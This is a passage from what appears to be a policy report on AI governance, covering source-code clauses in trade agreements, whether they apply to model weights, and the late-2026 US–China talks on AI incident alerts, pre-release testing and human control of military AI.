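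Some agreements also stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. The North American agreement also covers algorithms expressed in that code, but allows regulators to ask for either in a specific investigation. This protection does not clearly cover model weights, because nobody writes them as source code, so a regulator that wanted a copy for testing could argue that the clause did not apply. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for WTO proposals on data flows, local servers and source code, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

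### The US–China dialogue after Shenzhen

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Later that week the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November.

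On 10 November, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. A few days later the alert mechanism was still not operational, and VOA reported that officials had been relying largely on direct contact between senior figures.

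President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

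The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. It did not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out, although China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week over the new American rule on foreign data centres.

The announced subjects do not include hosted access or open release, and the closest is testing before release. If the two governments agreed on common tests, Chinese officials could apply them when a developer registers a model for publication, and American officials would have more reason to trust the results. Nothing announced so far commits either government to delaying a release because of a bad result. An alert about an open model might still give the other country time to fix its software if it came before the weights were published.

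Bessent continued to call some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
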